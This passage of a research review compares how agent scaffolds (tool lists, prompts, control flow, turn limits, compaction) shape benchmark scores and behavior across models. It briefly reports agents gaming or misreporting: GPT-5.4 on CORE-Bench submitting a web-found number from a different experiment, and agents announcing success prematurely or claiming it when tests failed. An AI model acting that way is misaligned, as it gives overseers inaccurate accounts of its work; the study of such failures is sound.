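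ARC-AGI-3 tests agents on unfamiliar turn-based games whose rules they have to work out, and scores them on how few actions they need compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard scaffold and 98.6 percent in a second one, both at maximum reasoning effort. In the standard scaffold, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The second scaffold also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations.

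OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* had reported a similar effect with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent with the same two changes. These results show how much lower a model can score when the scaffold discards its earlier reasoning. Each result covers a single model, so they are not evidence for or against convergence.

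### Evidence that scaffolds matter little

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is the largest of these comparisons. It tested 12 models in five scaffolds on 100 everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting records. Each of the 53,100 graded attempts passed only if it met every criterion for correctness and safety.

Average scores for the 12 models ranged from 18.8 to 62.5 percent. Averages for the five scaffolds ranged only from 42.9 percent for Claude Code to 45.2 percent for OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant. Across the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the model accounted for 95.7 percent of the variation in scores and the scaffold for 0.36 percent. The interaction between model and scaffold, together with noise, accounted for 4.0 percent.

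OpenClaw, which several of the authors maintain, came first, but it led Pi by only 0.01 points. The ranking is also sensitive to the scoring criteria. Dropping those about naming sources and avoiding outdated information moved Codex from fourth place to first.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from many agent benchmarks. After adjusting for each benchmark's difficulty, the best and worst models differed by 0.451 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the best and worst of four scaffolds differed by 0.087. However, the paper's statistical model has no interaction term, so it measures only a scaffold's average effect across models. A scaffold that helped one model and hurt another equally would appear to have no effect.

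*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compares Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7-Code on 36 AI research tasks. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its provider's scaffold and in OpenCode. Scores for the best of three attempts differed between scaffolds by at most 0.035, and the models ranked in the same order in every scaffold. Averages over the three attempts varied somewhat more. Kimi's average, for example, was 0.055 higher in its provider's scaffold than in Claude Code. Counting only the best attempt can therefore hide the fact that a scaffold makes a model less reliable.

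On Arjmandi's private tasks, the difference in score between the provider's own scaffold and a neutral one was −1.25 points for Claude Opus 4.8 and +1.25 for GPT-5.5. But the 95 percent intervals run from −10.0 to +7.5 and from −4.4 to +6.9, so the study doesn't rule out effects large enough to matter to an operator. Liu and Han (2026) find in *What Does a Harness Buy?* that changing the scaffold alters about as many task outcomes as a rerun does.

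*Agent Evaluation Reliability*, which analyzes the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, does not settle whether models or scaffolds move scores more. Pooling all nine benchmarks, it estimates a roughly 50 percent probability that scores vary more between models than between scaffolds. It also estimates how closely rankings of the same models would match under two different scaffolds, where 1 is perfect agreement. The estimate is 0.852 for CORE-Bench Hard but only 0.151 for Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing.

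The second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.577, because the leaderboard has only two scaffolds for that benchmark. Even an unlimited number of tasks would improve the reliability of model rankings by at most about 0.10 on the same scale, since the main gap in the data is the small number of scaffolds.

### Why the studies disagree

The shares of variation attributed to scaffolds and models depend most on which models are compared, because a share is always relative to whatever else varies. The table below applies the same decomposition to several sets of models. The rows for ShellBench's three leading models and for the grid by Zhang and colleagues are calculated from the published averages.

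| Models compared | Model | Scaffold | Interaction and noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues: 11 models, from 18.8 to 62.5 percent | 95.7% | 0.4% | 4.0% |
| The same study: the top five | 65.6% | 16.5% | 17.9% |
| The same study: the top three | 1.7% | 55.4% | 42.9% |
| Wang and colleagues: five open-weight models | 58% | 12% | 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues: three models with similar scores | 2.9% | 87.6% | 9.5% |

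ShellBench can therefore support either side. Across all its models, the scaffold makes almost no difference, but it matters much more than the model among the three leaders, whose averages are only 1.1 points apart. The Binding Constraint Thesis describes the latter case. An operator choosing between a frontier model and a cheap one should expect the model to matter more, but the scaffold may well be the bigger decision for an operator choosing among the top few models.

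The measured scaffold effect also depends on which scaffolds are compared. The five in ShellBench are all finished products whose developers have had time to fix obvious weaknesses. The largest effects elsewhere come from comparisons in which one scaffold lacks something important, such as retries, a suitable set of tools or access to earlier reasoning. Even within ShellBench, most of the scaffold effect among the top five models comes from Claude Code, where they average 52.8 percent, compared with 58.8 to 60.3 percent in the other four scaffolds.

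The scaffold's effect also depends on the benchmark. In ARC-AGI-3, a model needs to remember what it learned many moves ago, so a scaffold that discards the model's reasoning lowers its score substantially. Among the medical tasks, the scaffold mattered most when the agent had to search histories too long to fit in the model's context. Clinical calculations relied less on memory, and the variance between scaffolds on those tasks was only 18 percent of the variance between models.

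The headline numbers exaggerate the disagreement because GAIA's 28 points is the largest gap for any one model, while ShellBench's 42.9 to 45.2 percent are averages over 11 models. ShellBench's largest gap for one model is 17.9 points, for Muse Wonder Full, which scored 56.0 percent in Pi and 38.1 in Claude Code. The average scores of GAIA's three scaffolds on the harder questions are about 15 points apart, or 8 if interrupted attempts count as failures. GAIA still shows the larger effect, but the contrast is much smaller than 28 points against 2.

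### Whether stronger models depend less on the scaffold

A strong model could plausibly work around a poor scaffold. It might write its own search script when the search tool is bad, or plan without being prompted to. If so, scaffold effects should shrink as models improve.

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* stated this prediction in advance and rejected it. On the easier questions, the gap between the best and worst scaffold did shrink as ability rose within the Claude family, from 25 points for Haiku to 13 for Sonnet and 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, the gaps were 26, 22 and 28 points, so Opus, the strongest of the three, gained the most from a better scaffold. These figures again exclude the interrupted attempts.

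The ReAct scaffold's different tools also complicate this result. Between the two scaffolds with identical tools, Haiku's score differs by 26 points and Opus's by 1, which fits the original prediction. But model strength alone does not explain the pattern, because Gemini 3.1 Pro is stronger than Sonnet on this test, yet its score differs by 11 points and Sonnet's by 3.

In ShellBench, changing the scaffold moves the scores of stronger models by more percentage points. The median gap between a model's best and worst scaffold is 9.9 points for the top five models and 5.6 for the six weaker ones that ran in all five scaffolds. Part of this difference comes from measuring in percentage points, because a model that passes a fifth of its attempts has less room to fall. GPT-6 Luna, the weakest model, ranged from 15.1 to 21.3 percent, and GPT-6 Astra, the strongest, ranged from 55.4 to 65.3 percent.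 For both, the odds of passing are about 1.5 times as high in the best scaffold as in the worst, so by that measure they are about equally sensitive to the scaffold.

The evidence from ARC-AGI-3 is mixed. Switching to the second scaffold raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 36 points at maximum reasoning effort and by 80 points at low effort, so more reasoning partly made up for the weaker first scaffold. The same kind of switch raised the older GPT-5.6 Sol's score by only 25 points, though on a different set of games.

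The effect of the scaffold must shrink as a model approaches a perfect score in every scaffold. Apart from that, these studies give no good reason to expect better models to make the choice of scaffold unimportant.

### Whether a shared scaffold brings scores closer together

A large scaffold effect is not convergence. In the example with scores of 50 and 52 in one scaffold and 70 and 72 in another, the scaffold explains 99 percent of the variation, yet the models are two points apart in both. The decomposition shows why. Apart from noise, the gap between models A and B in scaffold h is

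(α_A − α_B) + (γ_Ah − γ_Bh)

The scaffold effect β_h raises or lowers both models equally, so it cancels. Only the interaction can change the gap.

On the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 each scored 34 points lower with the general-purpose scaffold than with SWE-agent, so Sonnet's lead stayed at 22 points.

In the grid by Zhang and colleagues, where scaffolds most clearly moved scores more than models did, the gap between the best and worst models was 3.0 points in the minimal scaffold, 2.5 in the improved one and 5.0 in the full one, which had the most guidance and checking. With only two runs per model-scaffold pair, the differences between these gaps could easily be noise.

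Some scaffolds do have a much narrower spread than others:

| Test | Narrowest spread between models | Widest spread |
|---|---|---|
| Koc and colleagues: top five models | 10.7 points, in Pi | 24.9 points, in Claude Code |
| *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*: five models, harder questions | 35 points, in planner-actor-rater | 64 points, in the plan-first scaffold |
| Wang and colleagues: three models, patient histories | 8 points, in Claude Code | 32 points, in OpenClaw |

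Models' scores converged most clearly on the patient-history test. In the ZeroClaw scaffold, GPT-OSS-120B scored 36 percent, Gemma 4 scored 49 percent and Qwen 3.6 scored 67 percent. In Claude Code, they scored 80, 78 and 86 percent. The weaker models gained the most, as one would expect if a good scaffold supplied something they lacked. But the test has only 23 tasks, and Claude Code did not narrow the gaps elsewhere. On browser tasks, the three models' scores spanned 32 points in ZeroClaw and 37 in Claude Code. In ShellBench, model scores vary more in Claude Code than in any other scaffold.

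*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* gives a small example of a scaffold change widening the gap between models. On simulated customer-service tasks, adding worked examples to the prompt tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Each configuration had only 15 tasks, so the gap grew from one task to three.

Every study has some scaffolds with narrow gaps between models and others with wide ones. This is expected because a model's interaction terms, by construction, add up to zero across the scaffolds in a study. If one scaffold reduces model A's lead over model B below its average, another must raise it above. Singling out the scaffold with the narrowest gap after seeing the results therefore proves little.

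The ShellBench scores allow a proper test, with shared scaffolds set against separate ones, for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Claude Fable 5.2 passed 63.0 percent in Claude Code and GPT-6 Astra 64.7 percent in Codex, so in their own providers' scaffolds they were 1.7 points apart. When the two models shared a scaffold, the gaps were:

| Shared scaffold | Claude Fable 5.2 | GPT-6 Astra | Gap |
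|---|---|---|---|
| Hermes | 65.3 | 64.7 | 0.6 |
| OpenClaw | 60.0 | 62.4 | 2.4 |
| Pi | 61.0 | 65.3 | 4.3 |
| Codex | 60.0 | 64.7 | 4.7 |
| Claude Code | 63.0 | 55.4 | 7.6 |

In four of the five shared scaffolds, the models' scores were further apart than when each model used its own provider's scaffold. The results for GPT-6.1 Sol were similar. It was 0.6 points from Fable when each used its own provider's scaffold, and between 0.6 and 9.8 points away when they shared one. ShellBench scores typically vary by about 2 points between runs, so the smaller differences are not meaningful. The gaps in Claude Code are harder to explain by this variation, and they arise because both OpenAI models score much lower there while Fable does not. For these pairs, sharing a scaffold did not bring scores closer together, and sharing Claude Code moved them further apart.

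## How tools, prompts and control flow shape what a model does

Records of what agents do are better evidence than scores for judging whether a shared scaffold makes different models behave alike. These records show that changing the tools, control flow or prompt can greatly change a model's behavior, but they give much weaker support to the claim that different models come to behave alike in the same scaffold.

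### What a tool list permits and encourages

With each request, a scaffold sends the model a list of tools, giving each tool's name, arguments and purpose. If the model asks for a tool that is not on the list, the scaffold returns an error. If none of the listed tools can run tests, the agent can't run them, whichever provider's model it uses.

This limit is strict only when the tools are narrow. A built-in editing tool adds no new ability for a model that already has a command line, but it can still change what the model does by making one way of editing easier than the others.

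Descriptions matter most when several tools would do the job, because a model that has not yet tried a tool has little else to go on. Suppose the agent working on the hotel bug has two search tools, one that returns the first match and one that returns every match. If the first tool's description calls it the recommended way to search, models from several providers might all choose it and miss the invoice page. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) found that small edits to a description can substantially shift a model's choice. The edits included an assertive phrase, a claim that the tool is actively maintained, and an example of its use.

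Hasan and colleagues studied 856 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting tools to models, and found at least one quality problem in 97.1 percent of the tool descriptions. *Advertising to Agents* (2026), which measures how the framing of descriptions biases tool choice, cites this study.

But the same list doesn't necessarily push every model in the same direction. *Advertising to Agents* also cites research that found shopping agents' bias toward products in certain positions differed between models.

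### How three models read figures in CORE-Bench

*Life After Benchmark Saturation* gives an example of a scaffold changing a model's usual behavior. In CORE-Bench, an agent receives the code and data behind a published paper and has to reproduce one of its results. When the question concerns a figure, the agent can draw the figure and read the answer from the image, or it can sometimes take the answer from the code's text output.

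The study ran each of Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in its provider's own scaffold, in OpenCode and in CORE-Agent. Every configuration attempted the same 39 tasks. A language model sorted all 390 logs by how the agent had obtained its answer. The table shows the share of runs in which the answer came from an image.

| Model | Provider's own scaffold | CORE-Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3% (Claude Code) | 62% |
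| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% (Claude Code) | 31% |
| GPT-5.4 | 1% (Codex) | 56% |

For Opus 4.5, this is a change from one run in 39 to 24.

On a task about the sharing of political news, Opus 4.6 in Claude Code ran the relevant scripts and computed the group averages without drawing the plot. In CORE-Agent, it drew the plot and used a vision model to read it. The vision model identified the wrong group, and Opus caught the error only because it had also written its own version of the analysis.

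Reading an image worked well when agents had run the paper's code cleanly, with 93 percent of their answers right. Accuracy was only 47 percent when they had abandoned the original code and 60 percent when they had given up on running code altogether. These fallbacks account for much of CORE-Agent's lower accuracy.

CORE-Agent changed the habits of all three models, but it did not make them more alike than they were in their own providers' scaffolds. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were 2 percentage points apart in their providers' scaffolds and 6 points apart in CORE-Agent, where Opus 4.6 was 25 points below GPT-5.4. Claude Code and Codex apparently both lead models to rely on text output, so the models were already similar in separate scaffolds. The gap is much larger when only one model uses CORE-Agent. Opus 4.5 in CORE-Agent and GPT-5.4 in Codex are 61 points apart, and the models are more alike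 when they share CORE-Agent than in that pairing.

These runs differed in more than their scaffolds. Both Opus models had extended reasoning switched on in Claude Code and off in CORE-Agent, which also allowed more time per task. Badertdinov and Golubev found that raising the effort setting of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from low to extra high increased its actions per task from 31.3 to 54.4, but Python scripts made up at most 0.3 percent of its edits at every effort level. This suggests that reasoning settings alone would not explain a jump from 3 to 62 percent, although the tasks and models are different.

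Agents in different scaffolds also dealt differently with code that would not run. In Codex, agents repaired the original code directly 82 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent in CORE-Agent. Across all scaffolds, direct repairs succeeded 95.2 percent of the time and rewrites from scratch 67.8 percent. The gap was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents tried both, so task difficulty alone does not explain it. But Codex ran only GPT-5.4, while CORE-Agent ran all three models, so part of the difference between the scaffolds may come from the models.

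Models could still respond differently to the same obstacle. On one task, CORE-Agent's links to the data files pointed to the wrong folder. GPT-5.4 left the links broken, searched the web for the paper's published results and submitted a number from a different experiment. Opus 4.6 replaced the links with correct ones and solved the task.

The same model can behave differently in two versions of the same scaffold. GPT-5.1 ran only about two-thirds as many commands in Codex 0.130.0 as in Codex 0.122, and its accuracy was much lower in the newer version. Two agents that share a scaffold may therefore be less alike than an operator expects if only one has been updated.

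### How two models edit files

Badertdinov and Golubev compare how two models read and edit files on 110 Python tasks, with each model in its own provider's scaffold and in a common one similar to SWE-agent. The editing methods include shell redirection, which writes text to a file with a command, and short Python scripts that open a file, replace some text and save it.

| Scaffold | Model | Reads: built-in tool | Edits: built-in tool | Edits: Python script | Edits: shell redirection |
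|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | Claude Opus 4.7 | 5.5% | 37.0% | 4.6% | 24.4% |
| Common | GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 69.0% | 14.9% |
| Claude Code | Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.5% | 92.4% | 0.2% | 5.4% |
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 30.9% | 54.6% | 7.1% |

Both models used built-in editing far more in their own providers' scaffolds. Opus 4.7 made almost all of its edits that way. GPT-5.5 still made more than half of its edits in Codex with Python scripts, so having a convenient tool available did not fully determine how a model edited.

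In the common scaffold, the two models edited very differently. GPT-5.5 wrote Python scripts for 69.0 percent of its edits and almost never used the built-in tool, while Opus 4.7 used the built-in tool for 37.0 percent and Python for 4.6 percent. Sharing a scaffold did little to make their editing more alike, according to a rough calculation that counts all the methods missing from the table as one. In the common scaffold, 64 percent of one model's edits would have to change method to match the other model's mix, compared with 62 percent when each model is in its own provider's scaffold.

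Opus 4.7 used a built-in tool for 90.5 percent of its file reads in Claude Code, while GPT-5.5 used none in Codex. In the common scaffold, both read files mostly through the command line, especially with `sed -n`, which prints a chosen range of lines. That command accounted for 58.8 percent of Opus's reads and 87.4 percent of GPT-5.5's. The two models thus became more alike in how they read files but stayed about as different in how they changed them, so a claim that a scaffold makes models converge has to specify the behavior.

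The table can't show why Opus 4.7 uses the built-in tools so readily in Claude Code. The tools may suit it better, the prompt may include an instruction to prefer them, or Anthropic may have trained it to use them. Any effect of that training would be absent when an operator runs another provider's model in Claude Code.

### From fixed pipelines to open loops

Control flow determines how far the model can choose the order of its work. In Agentless, it has almost no choice. *Same Signal, Different Semantics* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes Agentless as a pipeline that narrows the search from files to functions to lines, then generates a fix and validates it in a single pass. On the hotel bug, every model would follow these stages in this order, and if the fix broke the invoice page, the model could not go back and search again. In an open loop such as SWE-agent's, the model chooses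 each action and continues until it decides to stop. Moatless Tools falls between the two.

Oderinwale offers two ways to place scaffolds on this scale. One is the entropy of an agent's procedures, which is higher when the agent spreads its work over more of them. The other is how often a statistical model correctly predicts the agent's next action, compared with a simple baseline.

| Scaffold | Models | Entropy (bits) | Procedures that cover 90% of the work | Next action: baseline | Next action: predictor |
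|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | Claude 3.5 | 0.00 | 1 | 31% | 82% |
| Moatless Tools | DeepSeek-V3 | 3.71 | 12 | 65% | 73% |
| DARS-Agent | DeepSeek-R1 | 4.44 | 19 | 30% | 46% |
| SWE-agent | Six Claude and GPT models | 5.14 to 5.76 | 32 to 49 | 13 to 51% | 46 to 61% |

Entropy rises steadily as the scaffold leaves more to the model. The prediction results follow this pattern less closely. Agentless is the easiest to predict, as expected, but for Moatless Tools the predictor adds only 8 points because the baseline is already right 65 percent of the time.

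Agentless's tight scaffold makes models behave more predictably almost by definition. Whether the other constrained scaffolds do the same is uncertain, because each ran only one model. DeepSeek-V3 might be just as repetitive in SWE-agent. Some of an agent's predictability can come from the model, as Claude 4 shows. Even in SWE-agent's open loop, the baseline predicted its next action correctly 51 percent of the time, and the predictor, at 61 percent, was only 10 points better. About 60 percent of Claude 4's transitions between actions went from one file read to another.

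Claude 3.5 is the only model in the data that ran in two scaffolds. It averaged 32.7 steps per task in SWE-agent and 13.0 in Agentless, and the Jensen-Shannon divergence between its two sets of trajectories was 0.533. The divergence between generations of models in the same family was 0.518, so changing the scaffold altered this model's behavior about as much as switching to another generation of the same family. The effect is large, but Agentless was the most restrictive scaffold in the study.

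Ma and colleagues cover far more scaffolds, analyzing 64,380 attempts at SWE-bench tasks by 126 configurations in 43 scaffolds. They isolated the scaffold's effect by following each of three models (Claude 4 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o) through six to eight scaffolds, and the model's effect by comparing 33 models in mini-SWE-agent. Changing only the scaffold produced large differences in every type of action they measured.

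The open loop in mini-SWE-agent also let the length of a run vary widely between models. Weak models stopped after short sequences of actions, while strong ones often continued for more than 40 turns.

The scaffold can also change what a behavior means. Ma and colleagues tested whether agents solve more tasks when they run into fewer errors. Successful runs had lower error rates in 47 configurations but higher error rates in 48. In one scaffold, a series of errors may mean that the agent is stuck, while in another it may mean that the agent is testing its changes and fixing what fails.

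The relationship between the number of turns and success varied across configurations. The scaffold explained 64 percent of that variation, and the model family explained 10 percent. The gap between these figures exaggerates the scaffold's lead because there were 43 scaffolds but only six model families, and a variable with many categories can fit the data partly by chance. When Ma and colleagues shuffled the scaffold labels at random, the labels still explained 33 percent on average across the behaviors they tested, though this is well below the 64 percent that the real labels explained for the number of turns.

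### What prompts change

A prompt can request the same order of work that a pipeline enforces. The difference is that the model can ignore it.

*Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) compares the same models in SWE-agent, whose instructions are about 350 characters long, and in OpenHands, whose 5,602-character instructions set out an eight-phase workflow. Agents wrote more scripts to reproduce the bug in SWE-agent and searched more in OpenHands. Total checking was almost the same, at 18.2 actions per trajectory in one scaffold and 20.0 in the other. Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that prompts affect which tools an agent uses more than how much work it does. But the two scaffolds also have different tools, so the prompts may not be responsible for the difference.

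They also argue that prompts have less influence on stronger models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19.4 percentage points more tasks in OpenHands than in SWE-agent, while Claude 4 Sonnet solved only 3.8 points more. This is weak evidence about behavior, since a model could change its methods completely and still solve the same number of tasks. The small gap also depends on which scaffolds are compared. In the same dataset, Claude 4 Sonnet solved 76.8 percent of tasks in EPAM's scaffold, 10.2 points more than in SWE-agent.

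Prompts also differ between scaffolds because they are written for different models. nilenso's *How System Prompts Define Agent Behavior* (2026) reports that replacing the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every request, can make one coding agent feel like another. It also says that builders use these prompts to correct unwanted behavior in particular models. A prompt that corrects one provider's model may not correct another's, so giving every model the same prompt could make their differences more visible.

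*Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates advice from requirements more clearly. Agents chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000. The benchmark trained a small vision-language model on the selection and returned its scores, and the agent then tried again, for ten rounds. Everything except the choice of data was fixed.

Given only a task description, agents mostly made small adjustments, such as taking slightly more examples from one source. The researchers then gave Claude Code four kinds of extra guidance. Two were optional: a list of possible strategies, and summaries of published methods. A third required the agent to write down an observation, a hypothesis and supporting evidence before each change. The fourth required it to choose a published method each round, adapt it, implement it in code and check the resulting dataset.

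| Guidance | Rounds with a new kind of strategy | Rounds based on concrete evidence | Rounds with only a shallow change | Mean score | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 57% | 47% | 33.7 | 34.0 |
| Optional: list of strategies | 43% | 51% | 46% | 33.8 | 34.0 |
| Optional: summaries of methods | 38% | 70% | 37% | 33.6 | 33.7 |
| Required: hypothesis and evidence | 34% | 91% | 9% | 32.9 | 33.3 |
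| Required: adapt a published method | 67% | 100% | 0% | 34.0 | 34.9 |

With the optional guidance, the agent considered a wider range of strategies but usually carried out the version that took the least work. Its best result with the list of strategies came from another adjustment to the mix of sources. When it had to adapt a published method, it took a new approach, selecting examples that were difficult for the model and then removing the most difficult ones because they were likely to be faulty. This produced the best score in the experiment.

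Binding instructions that required a hypothesis and evidence nearly eliminated shallow changes, but they lowered the mean score by 0.8 points. The percentages also need some caution, because an agent that must cite a published method in every round will look well grounded. The binding protocols also included a rule about rotating between categories of method, which by itself would produce more new strategies. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they changed several things at once and can't tell which one mattered.

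For convergence, the main limitation is that the extra guidance was tested only in Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. A binding protocol plausibly makes different models follow the same steps, but this one left the choice of method to the agent, so two models could follow it equally well and produce very different datasets.

### One prompt for models from several providers

The most direct test would be to give models from several providers the same prompt and tools, then compare their actions. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (Yagubyan, 2026) ran most of this experiment. Six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta received the same deliberately minimal system prompt and the same ten simulated tools for jobs such as searching email and scheduling meetings. Each model attempted 19 tasks ten times, producing 1,140 trajectories in total.

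Yagubyan measured how similar each model's runs were to one another. For each pair of runs, Yagubyan counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence of tool names into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence and subtracted the result from 1. If one run searches, reads, edits and tests, and another skips the reading, the similarity is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

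Average similarity was 0.87, ranging from 0.71 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.92 for GPT-4.1-mini. The arguments that models gave the tools, such as search terms and dates, varied more, with an average consistency of 0.69. Sequences were more consistent for clear tasks (0.89) than for ambiguous ones (0.79).

These rerun baselines compare each model only with itself, so they don't measure how similar the models were to each other. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 could each repeat its own sequence almost perfectly while using different tools from the other. Yagubyan published the trajectories, so anyone could compare the two models directly. Even if they chose nearly the same tools in the same order, the cause could be the tasks rather than the scaffold, since a request to look up a contact and send an email leaves little room for variation. A comparison with a second scaffold would be needed to tell.

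## Budgets, stopping rules and shared ways of failing

Even a scaffold that leaves every action to the model decides when the run ends. Suppose an agent keeps trying edits to the hotel's invoice page that don't work. It runs out of turns if the scaffold has a limit of 40 turns (requests to the model), or times out if the time limit is tight. If the scaffold summarizes the history, the agent may lose the error message and repeat an edit that already failed. If any reply without a tool call ends the run, the agent may end it by announcing that the bug is fixed. Any model could fail in these ways, so a shared rule might make different models fail in the same way.

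### Turn and time limits

Which limit an agent reaches depends partly on the task. *Aegis* (2025) allowed each task 20 turns and 20,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that models read and write). Running out of either caused 45 percent of failures on retail tasks and 83 percent on customer-records tasks. Retail agents mostly ran out of turns during long conversations, while customer-records agents mostly ran out of tokens because their tools returned so much data.

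How often agents reach the limit also depends on the model. *CodeClash* (2025) allowed 30 turns per round, and only some models frequently used all of them. In *WorldBench* (2026), a test of multilingual agents, weaker models reached the step limit more often. Reaching the limit accounted for 43 percent of EuroLLM-9B's failures, while stronger models failed mostly by producing the wrong output.

But if tasks are long enough, a time limit can make nearly every model fail in the same way. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave 17 models 90 minutes for each of 46 long command-line tasks. All but one of the models ran in the Terminus-2 scaffold. Of the 660 unsolved runs they classified, 518 ended because time ran out, the most common ending for every model. The benchmark's design contributed to this, since its builders had adjusted the tasks until they were hard for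 one model to solve within 90 minutes.

A run can time out without the time limit being the reason it failed. In *Reveree*, Benkraouda, Cai and colleagues (2026) ran nine models in one scaffold on puzzles about how compiled programs work. Few of the failed runs succeeded when given extra budget, and the runs that timed out had earned on average only 10 to 35 percent of the available credit, depending on the model.

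Small design choices affect what an agent has produced when its budget runs out. *Do Coding Agents Reuse Existing Code or Reinvent the Wheel?* (2026) added a counter to mini-SWE-agent that shows how many commands the agent has used. Without it, agents tended to spend the whole budget exploring and submit nothing. *Imaging-101* (2026) compares a free loop, where an agent can run out of budget before it has written a program, with a fixed pipeline. The pipeline produces a complete program in its first cycle, so running out of budget leaves a program with an unrepaired defect.

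Without a limit, an agent that is failing at its task may never stop. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) found potential endless loops in 47 of 6,549 agent projects. In one project, the software kept requesting a plan from the model until it received one it could parse.

### Compaction

Compaction can lead an agent to misjudge its own progress. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) surveyed 29 compaction prompts, most of which require the summary to include decisions and next steps. The agent then can't distinguish a plan in the summary from an established fact. On the hotel bug, it might treat a planned repair to the invoice page as finished.

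Lost history can also cause agents to time out. In one training run described in *T1* (2026), a wrong setting caused 98.3 percent of attempts at a full summary to fail, and the scaffold kept only a short fragment of the history. Agents repeated finished work, and their average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. More of them reached the time limit, but counting timeouts would not have been enough to identify the cause.

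Min, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents*, studied these effects in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. With MiniMax-M3, the first action after compaction failed about 11 percentage points more often than it did with the recent history intact. When a run was due to end, the model ended it in 66.6 percent of samples with the full history, but in only 44.6 percent with a very short summary.

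They then compared two models on 168 tasks, with room for about 4,000 tokens of history:

| What the model sees | MiniMax-M3 | Kimi-K2.7-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 85.7% | 82.7% |
| Most recent entries only | 63.7% | 58.3% |
| History with less important words deleted | 68.2% | 35.7% |
| Summary, using OpenClaw's prompt | 71.4% | 46.1% |
| Summary, using a prompt optimized with MiniMax-M3 | 77.1% | 84.5% |

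Dropping old entries lowered the two models' scores by about the same amount. OpenClaw's prompt lowered MiniMax's score by 14 points and Kimi's by 37, which widened the gap between them from 3 points to 25. Each model wrote its own summaries, but poor summaries can't fully explain the difference, because deleting words also lowered Kimi's score far more than MiniMax's. A shared compaction rule can therefore harm both models and make their results less alike.

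### Declaring success

If a run ends whenever the model stops, a pause can become a failure. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) describes a run in which Qwen3.7-Max finished the first stage of a research task and announced that it was ready for its next instruction. A person could have told it to continue, but the run ended after four turns with no experiment done and scored zero.

*Done, But Not Sure* (2026), a study of agents that act in physical or simulated spaces, distinguishes finishing a task from reporting it finished. An agent can report success too early, or finish the task and fail to report it. *Bounded Loops* (2026) cites research on such agents in which systems that reached the goal about equally often differed by up to 19.7 percentage points in measured success.

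### Two models in three scaffolds

In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) make the most direct claim that scaffolds have their own ways of failing. They ran Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.5 in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands-SDK on 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro, a set of command-line problems. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task once, with nearly the same prompt and a 900-second limit. Goose and OpenHands-SDK also had a 40-turn limit, but OpenCode had none because the testing software offered no way to set one.

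Pass rates differed little between scaffolds, at 48 to 50 percent for Qwen and 38 to 46 percent for MiniMax. But with either model, reported token use per solved task was about 40 times as high in OpenCode as in Goose. Some of this gap may come from how the scaffolds count tokens. Goose's figures for Qwen work out to only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little if each request includes the conversation so far. With both models, OpenCode also averaged about two turns per task in which the agent neither changed a file nor ran a new command, compared with 0.2 to 0.3 in Goose.

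Vats and Golev gave each run one label, checking first for timeouts, crashes and infrastructure errors, then for success, then for running out of turns. They labeled the remaining runs VERIFY if the agent had called a finishing tool and REASON if it had not.

| Scaffold | Model | Solved | Out of time | Out of turns | REASON: stopped, no finish call | VERIFY: finish call, tests failed | Crash | Infrastructure error |
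|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goose | Qwen | 23 | 3 | 1 | 20 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Goose | MiniMax | 17 | 7 | 8 | 15 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| OpenCode | Qwen | 25 | 5 | 0 | 15 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenCode | MiniMax | 22 | 10 | 0 | 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| OpenHands-SDK | Qwen | 25 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| OpenHands-SDK | MiniMax | 21 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The "Solved" column contains six fewer runs than the pass rates imply, apparently because a run that passed the tests but also timed out or crashed counts as a timeout or crash.

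According to Vats and Golev, Goose agents typically stop without claiming success, OpenHands-SDK agents wrongly claim success or run out of turns, and OpenCode agents run out of time. Because both models show these patterns, Vats and Golev call them "scaffold properties rather than model properties".

The counts don't support this distinction between Goose and OpenCode. REASON makes up 58 percent of unsolved runs in each, and with MiniMax, OpenCode even has one more such run than Goose. OpenCode has more timeouts, 15 against 10, but it has no turn limit, so it could not have any "Out of turns" failures, while Goose has nine. Counting both columns, 32 percent of Goose's unsolved runs and 28 percent of OpenCode's exhausted a budget. Twenty OpenCode runs went to 40 turns or more, so Goose's turn limit would probably have changed some labels.

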